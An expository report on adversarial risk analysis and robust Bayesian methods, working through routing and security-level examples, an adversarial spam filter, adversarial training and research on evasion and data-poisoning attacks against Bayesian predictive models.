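In *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2016), a chapter in a Springer collection on robustness, Ríos Insua, Ruggeri, César Alfaro and Javier Gomez state that robust Bayesian methodology "has yet to be used in ARA" (adversarial risk analysis). They name one direct application, *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2012), by Laura McLay, Casey Rothschild and Seth Guikema. McLay and her colleagues study a sequential game in which the Attacker sees the defence only through unreliable signals, and each side reasons a limited number of levels deep. They set upper and lower bounds on the parameters instead of asking for exact distributions, and compute the outcome under the worst combination. They cite work on robust control and robust dynamic programming, which come from operations research.

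The ARA of 2009 should not be described as an application of the methods in the 2000 volume, because the volume's two editors were in a good position to know whether anyone had used those methods in ARA. A looser influence is quite possible, since the same person worked on both and neither requires exact inputs that nobody has. But this is an inference from comparing the methods, and ARA's founders credit Raiffa, Kadane and Larkey.

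### Testing the game, then the forecast

The 2016 chapter combines the two lines of work by applying the robustness cycle to adversaries. The analyst first computes the game-theoretic solution, then varies the Attacker's utilities and probabilities within stated classes. If the Defender's best choice hardly changes, or the Nash choice never falls far short of the best, she can use the game-theoretic solution. Otherwise, that solution depends too heavily on the assumption that she knows the Attacker's judgements, and the analyst turns to ARA.

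The analyst then also tests the ARA solution by varying the distribution F. If the answer changes, the Defender needs more information about the Attacker. Ríos Insua and colleagues note that more simulation draws will typically not help, because they reduce the noise in the forecast but not the uncertainty about F. Minimax regret is again the last resort, and an analyst who uses it should warn the Defender that the answer is not robust.

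In their example, an organisation is planning a trip, with costs in units of 100,000. A safe route costs 1. A dangerous route is free, and protection on it costs 0.5. An attack there would destroy some of the organisation's assets, and losing all of them would cost 2. The organisation expects an attack to destroy 30% of them with protection and 70% without. It is risk-averse, and its utility is −exp(3x) for a total cost of x. The Attacker pays 0.1 to attack and gains 0.3 times the fraction destroyed. He likes risk, and he expects to destroy slightly less than a third of the assets whether or not the organisation protects them.

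Under common knowledge, the attacker's expected utility is 1.001 if he attacks on the protected route, 1.002 if he attacks on the unprotected one, and 1 if he does nothing. He therefore attacks whether or not the route is protected, and the organisation's Nash choice is the safe route, with a utility of −20.08. The organisation thus pays 100,000 because of margins of 0.001 and 0.002. If the attacker's gain were 0.29 rather than 0.3, he would not attack, and the organisation's best choice would be the dangerous route with no protection (calculated for this report).

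The authors test this solution by varying the gain from 0.1 to 0.5 and the four parameters of his beliefs within set ranges. Over 1,000 random draws, the Nash choice is the protected route 45.4% of the time, the safe route 31% and the unprotected route 23.6%. The safe route can fall short of the best choice by up to 19.08, which they consider too much, so they move to adversarial risk analysis (ARA).

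They now treat every value in each range as equally likely and forecast the Attacker's response from 10,000 draws.

| Route | Utility if attacked | Utility if not attacked | Forecast probability of attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | −29.67 | −4.48 | 0.406 | −14.7 |
| Unprotected | −106.03 | −1 | 0.764 | −81.2 |
| Safe | −20.08 | −20.08 | none | −20.08 |

ARA picks the protected route. The chapter's figures imply that this route is better than the safe one as long as the probability of an attack on it is below about 0.62 (a calculation made for this report). The forecast of 0.406 could therefore be about 0.2 too low without changing the decision.

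Second, minimax regret gives a different answer if the Defender applies it to the original ranges, with no distribution over them. The chapter allows this as an alternative to ARA when the game solution is unstable. The Defender's outcome depends on whether the Attacker would strike each of the two dangerous options, so there are four cases.

| The Attacker would strike | Approximate share of draws | Regret, protected | Regret, unprotected | Regret, safe |
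|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.31 | 9.59 | 85.95 | 0 |
| Only the unprotected route | 0.45 | 0 | 101.55 | 15.60 |
| Only the protected route | 0.10 | 28.67 | 0 | 19.08 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 3.48 | 0 | 19.08 |

The largest regret is 19.08 for the safe route and 28.67 for the protected one, so the safe route is the minimax regret choice. The distribution over the Attacker's judgements therefore changes the decision, because it gives a weight of only about 0.10 to an Attacker who would strike only the protected route.

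The ranges allow such an Attacker, but he seems odd because he may expect to destroy up to 75% of the assets when they are protected and never more than about 44% when they are not. If the Defender thinks that nobody would believe this, she can exclude him, as robust Bayesians exclude priors that no expert would hold. The largest regret for the protected route then drops to 9.59, and minimax regret and ARA lead to the same choice.

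The last test replaces the uniform distributions with beta distributions on the same ranges, which can put more weight on either side, in the middle or at the ends. The protected route is best in all 100 runs. But these runs vary only the shape of each distribution, and changing the limits can change which route is best. By this report's rough calculation, if the Attacker's gain were equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, rather than from 0.1 to 0.5, the forecast probability of an attack on the protected route would be a little above 0.7. That is over the threshold of 0.62, so the safe route would be best.

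## Testing models of opponents in large games and machine learning, 2018 to 2026

In the routing example, the Defender had to state distributions for five things she didn't know about the Attacker, and the limits she set on one of them could change her decision. In *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information* (2020), Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo looked for ways to forecast an opponent when the Defender can state less than this. They used partial information, the subject of Ríos Insua's early work, and stochastic dominance, a way of ranking gambles without exact utilities.

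### Ruling out attacks without exact utilities

Sometimes rough bounds are enough. Suppose the Defender knows only a range for what each attack is worth to the Attacker. If the most he could get from attack a is less than the least he could get from attack a′, whatever she does, then he will never choose a:

if max U(d, a) < min U(d, a′) for every defence d, then P(a) = 0.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) give this rule in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* and suggest applying it in rounds. Once the Defender has ruled out an attack, a defence that was useful only against that attack may be dominated, and ruling out that defence may allow the Defender to rule out more attacks.

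Stochastic dominance can help when the ranges overlap, as they often will. In an example invented for this report, an Attacker can look for targets by sending a drone on one of three flights that cost the same.

| Flight | Finds none | Finds one | Finds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Night | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |

The high flight is more likely than the low flight to find at least one target (0.80 against 0.60) and to find two (0.30 against 0.20). Anyone who prefers more targets to fewer will therefore prefer the high flight, however much they value the second target. This is first-order stochastic dominance, and it lets the Defender rule out the low flight.

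The night flight is harder to exclude. It finds 1.1 targets on average, the same as the high flight, but its results vary more. An Attacker who dislikes risk therefore prefers the high flight (second-order dominance), while one who likes risk prefers the night flight. The Attacker in the routing example liked risk, so a Defender who applied the second-order rule to someone like him would exclude the flight he prefers. Even the first exclusion assumes that the Attacker agrees with the Defender about the chances in the table.

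Roponen and colleagues allow for incomplete information about the beliefs and preferences of all parties, including the Defender. In their military planning case study, the Defender wants to protect a supply company from an Attacker who uses drones for surveillance and to find targets for artillery. Advisers from the Finnish Defence Forces helped develop the scenario. Because the case study is a planning exercise, it illustrates the method but can't show whether real attackers behave as forecast.

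As with the broker's investments, dominance only shortens the list. To choose a defence, the Defender still needs probabilities for the remaining attacks or another decision rule.

The references in *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information* link it only weakly to the earlier work. They include the 2000 volume *Robust Bayesian Analysis* but not Ríos Insua's 1990 book. They also include a study by Liesiö and Salo on choosing investment projects with incomplete probabilities and utilities, so Salo may well have brought the idea of partial information from his own research.

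### Ten security protocols

A more explicit link appears in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (2020), a paper on computing solutions to large games by Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, including Ríos Insua. They cite his 1990 book and the 2000 volume for ways to judge whether a solution is stable, and choose regret from among these.

In their example, an organisation picks one of ten security levels, from 0 (nothing extra) to 9 (safe but cumbersome). Level 0 costs €0.05 million, and each further level adds the same amount. A successful attack destroys the whole business, worth €7 million. The chance that an attack succeeds falls from 0.50 at level 0 to 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. The Attacker sees the level before deciding. He gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €0.53 million if he fails. His utility for a gain of c million is exp(ec), where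 a higher e means more appetite for risk.

With full information and e = 1, the attacker attacks at every level up to 7 and stays away at levels 8 and 9. Level 8 is therefore the organisation's best choice, with level 9 close behind. But level 8 deters him only by a small margin, because he attacks whenever the chance of success exceeds about 0.06 (this report's calculation from these figures), and at level 8 the chance is 0.05.

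Ekin and colleagues tested the choice of level 8 in 10,000 runs, varying the Attacker each time. They drew values of e between 0 and 2 and varied his success probabilities slightly around their original values. Level 8 was best in only 25% of the runs, while level 9 was best in 42% and level 7 in 16%. The largest regret from choosing level 8 was 42.5% of the optimal expected utility, and they judged the solution too sensitive.

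They then used ARA, with e equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 and a beta distribution for each success probability. This time the best choice is level 9. A rough calculation from their inputs gives a probability of about 0.4 that the Attacker strikes at level 8. Level 8 saves the organisation only €50,000 compared with level 9, so it is worth choosing only if that probability is below about 0.03.

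To test the ARA choice, they divided both parameters of every beta distribution by 100. This multiplies the variance of the Attacker's success probabilities by 50.5, and level 9 is still best. The forecast changes a good deal, though. By the same rough calculation, the probability of an attack at level 8 falls to about 0.13, because a distribution this wide with a mean of 0.05 has most of its weight near zero. The choice stays the same because 0.13 is still well above 0.03.

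The test leaves the means of those distributions unchanged, so it covers a Defender who is too confident in her estimates of the Attacker's beliefs, but not one whose estimates are all too high or too low. It also keeps the range of e, the Attacker's gains and losses, and the assumption that he maximises expected utility. His attitude to risk matters a lot. An Attacker who was neutral to risk and used the original success probabilities would already stay away at level 5, which costs €200,000 less than level 9 (also calculated here). Ekin and colleagues recommend a fuller test that varies the distributions of both utilities and probabilities within classes and looks for the largest regret.

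Their ARA answer differs from the Nash equilibrium with full information. But Banks and colleagues show that when the Attacker moves second and sees the defence, ARA gives the same choice as Harsanyi's game-theoretic method, provided that the Defender's distribution over attackers serves as the prior over types. In such games, ARA adds a way to construct that prior.

Tests like these take a lot of computation because each change to the Attacker means solving the game again. Ordinary simulation works through every combination of defence and attack. Ekin and colleagues instead sample options in proportion to their expected utility, so the most frequently sampled option is the best one, and the number of samples does not depend on the number of options. In a game where each side chooses a share of its resources, ordinary simulation was faster at a precision of 0.1 (0.007 seconds against 0.24),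 but at a precision of 0.01 it took 13.5 seconds and the new method took 2.5.

*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* still describes the computing requirements of ARA as "non-negligible", since the analyst has to alternate between simulating the Attacker and optimising the defence. In a 2026 master's thesis on the cyber resilience of small firms, Tuomas Rajala found ARA appealing in concept but hard to apply to a specific case, because of the computation and the choice of parameters.

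### Forecasting a spammer

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, faces an opponent when people alter their messages or transactions to get past it. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in 2004, but assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo, Ríos Insua and Ruggeri dropped that assumption and used adversarial risk analysis (ARA) instead.

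Their filter receives a message x′ that a spammer may have altered. It considers every original message x that could have led to x′, and weights each one by the probability that a spammer would have made that change:

p(x′ | spam) = Σₓ P(x → x′) p(x | spam).

In ARA, each P(x → x′) is a forecast based on simulated spammers with different gains, costs, attitudes to risk and beliefs about whether the altered message will get through. Under common knowledge, each would be 0 or 1, because the filter could calculate exactly what the spammer does.

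The data were 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, each reduced to the presence or absence of 54 words. Naveiro and colleagues trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word to a spam message and did not change legitimate mail.

The attack greatly reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent within each class. The ARA filter kept an accuracy above 0.9. It did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on clean mail, largely because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. A spammer nearly always gained by adding a word, so the filter seldom judged a message to be unaltered spam. This advantage depends on spammers altering their messages. If they stopped, the same reasoning could let ordinary spam through, and comparing the ARA filter on attacked mail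 with naive Bayes on clean mail doesn't measure that risk.

In these first runs, the spammer's gains, costs and attitude to risk matched the averages that the filter assumed. The robustness test made the match less exact by changing what the spammer believed about his chance of being caught, which Naveiro and colleagues consider the hardest element to assess. They compared the ARA filter with a game-theoretic one that took a single value for this belief as known. When the spammer's belief was close to that value, the ARA filter performed about as well as the game-theoretic filter if it assumed little uncertainty, but worse if it assumed a lot. When the belief was further from that value, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy and the ARA filter remained accurate, scoring above 0.89 in every combination tested.

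The first test favoured the ARA filter because it drew the spammer's beliefs from the same kind of distribution that the filter assumed. The second test added errors spread evenly around the assumed value. The ARA filter again coped better than the game-theoretic one, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87. Both tests centred the errors on the filter's own estimate, much as the test of the ten protocols kept its means, so neither shows how the filter performs when it misjudges all spammers in the same direction.

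By 2026, a spam filter built on 54 words is mainly of historical interest, and its method of listing possible original messages does not scale. If a spammer could change any of the words, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible manipulations. Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling the original messages and limiting how many words the spammer could add.

### Averaging over attackers or preparing for the worst

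*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, in its 2025 version, extends the idea to other classifiers. Ríos Insua and his co-authors treat the original input x behind an observed input x′ as the unknown, and average the classifier's answers over it:

p(y | x′) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | x′) dx,

where y is the class. To draw plausible originals, they simulate the attacker's decision problem with uncertain utilities and probabilities. Doing this for every incoming item is slow, so for large problems they move the work into training and teach the classifier on simulated attacks.

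*A Unified Bayesian Framework for Adversarial Robustness* (October 2025), by Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, bases two kinds of defence on the same probability distribution, that of the altered input given the original. A defender can average over this distribution during training or use it during operation to infer the original input. Several existing defences are limiting cases of this approach. The advantage is that the defender has to state her assumptions about the attacker and can therefore vary them.

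The usual alternative is adversarial training, which prepares for the worst. For each training example, it looks for the alteration within a stated limit that does the most damage, and adjusts the classifier to cope with it. The two aims are

worst case: minimise the average of max L(x′, y) over all x′ within the limit

averaging: minimise the average of E[L(x′, y)] over x′ drawn from the attacker model,

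where L is the loss from a wrong answer. The first resembles the maximin rule in the choice between options A, B and C, and the second resembles putting a distribution over the class.

Either kind of preparation can reduce accuracy on clean data, because the classifier learns to rely less on features that an attacker could change, even when those features are informative. The following invented error rates show how the choice depends on the attacker.

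| Training | No attack | Mild attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| Averaged | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| Worst case | 10% | 11% | 13% |

If 70% of inputs are clean, 25% carry a mild attack and 5% a strong one, the overall error rates are 8.9%, 6.1% and 10.4%, so averaging is best. If the attacker model is wrong and the shares are actually 30% clean, 30% mild and 40% strong, averaging gives an error rate of 13.6% and worst-case training 11.5%. With mild attacks held at 25%, averaging remains better than worst-case training until strong attacks pass about 29% of inputs. A defender who thinks a 5% share of strong attacks is most likely but considers anything up to 20% plausible can therefore safely average without knowing the exact share.

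Worst-case training doesn't depend on what the attacker wants or how often he strikes, and it suits a defender whose opponent adapts. Once attackers learn that the averaged classifier is weak against strong attacks, they will use strong attacks more often, and a distribution estimated from past attacks will be out of date. ARA can represent this in principle, since it forecasts the attack separately for each defence, but this requires solving the attacker's problem again for every candidate classifier.

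Banks and colleagues object that planning for the most damaging response leads to pessimistic and expensive solutions, because opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating than such planning assumes. Their objection is to game theory, but it applies equally to a classifier that gives up six percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs to resist rare attacks. They also grant that game theorists have worked hard on such problems and that none of their own criticisms is decisive. The worst-case method still requires judgement about the attacker, because someone has to set a limit on how much the attacker can alter an input, and the protection may fail against an attack that exceeds it.

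### When someone has altered the data

The spam study assumed that nobody had tampered with the training emails. Tampering with training data is called poisoning, and altering the inputs to a trained model, as the spammer did, is called evasion. Using a Bayesian model does not protect against either. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua showed that altered inputs can shift both single predictions and the whole distribution of predicted values.

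Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) show in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* that removing a handful of training observations can reverse a Bayesian decision. Ríos Insua is not an author, though Naveiro has often written with him. Earlier work on these poisoning attacks assumed an attacker who wanted to control the entire posterior, but an attacker who only wants a different decision needs to control much less. The attacker in the paper knows the data, the prior, the model and the victim's utilities. This makes the attack a useful worst-case benchmark, but many real attackers would know less.

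Varying the prior will not necessarily reveal this kind of weakness. Suppose the engineer with the possibly faulty component has two equally strong tests that point in opposite directions, so that the posterior probability of a fault lies between 0.09 and 0.19. With a replacement threshold of 0.40, the engineer should leave the component alone under every prior in the class. If a supplier of replacement parts hides the favourable test, the range becomes 0.50 to 0.70, and the engineer should replace the component under every prior, so both analyses pass the robustness check.

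Naveiro and colleagues point out that a defender can use their method in reverse, to audit a decision. This is closely related to work by Broderick and colleagues (2023), who ask how few observations an analyst would have to drop to change a conclusion. In the engineer's case, dropping one is enough, which is a reason to find out who supplied the test results before working further on the prior.
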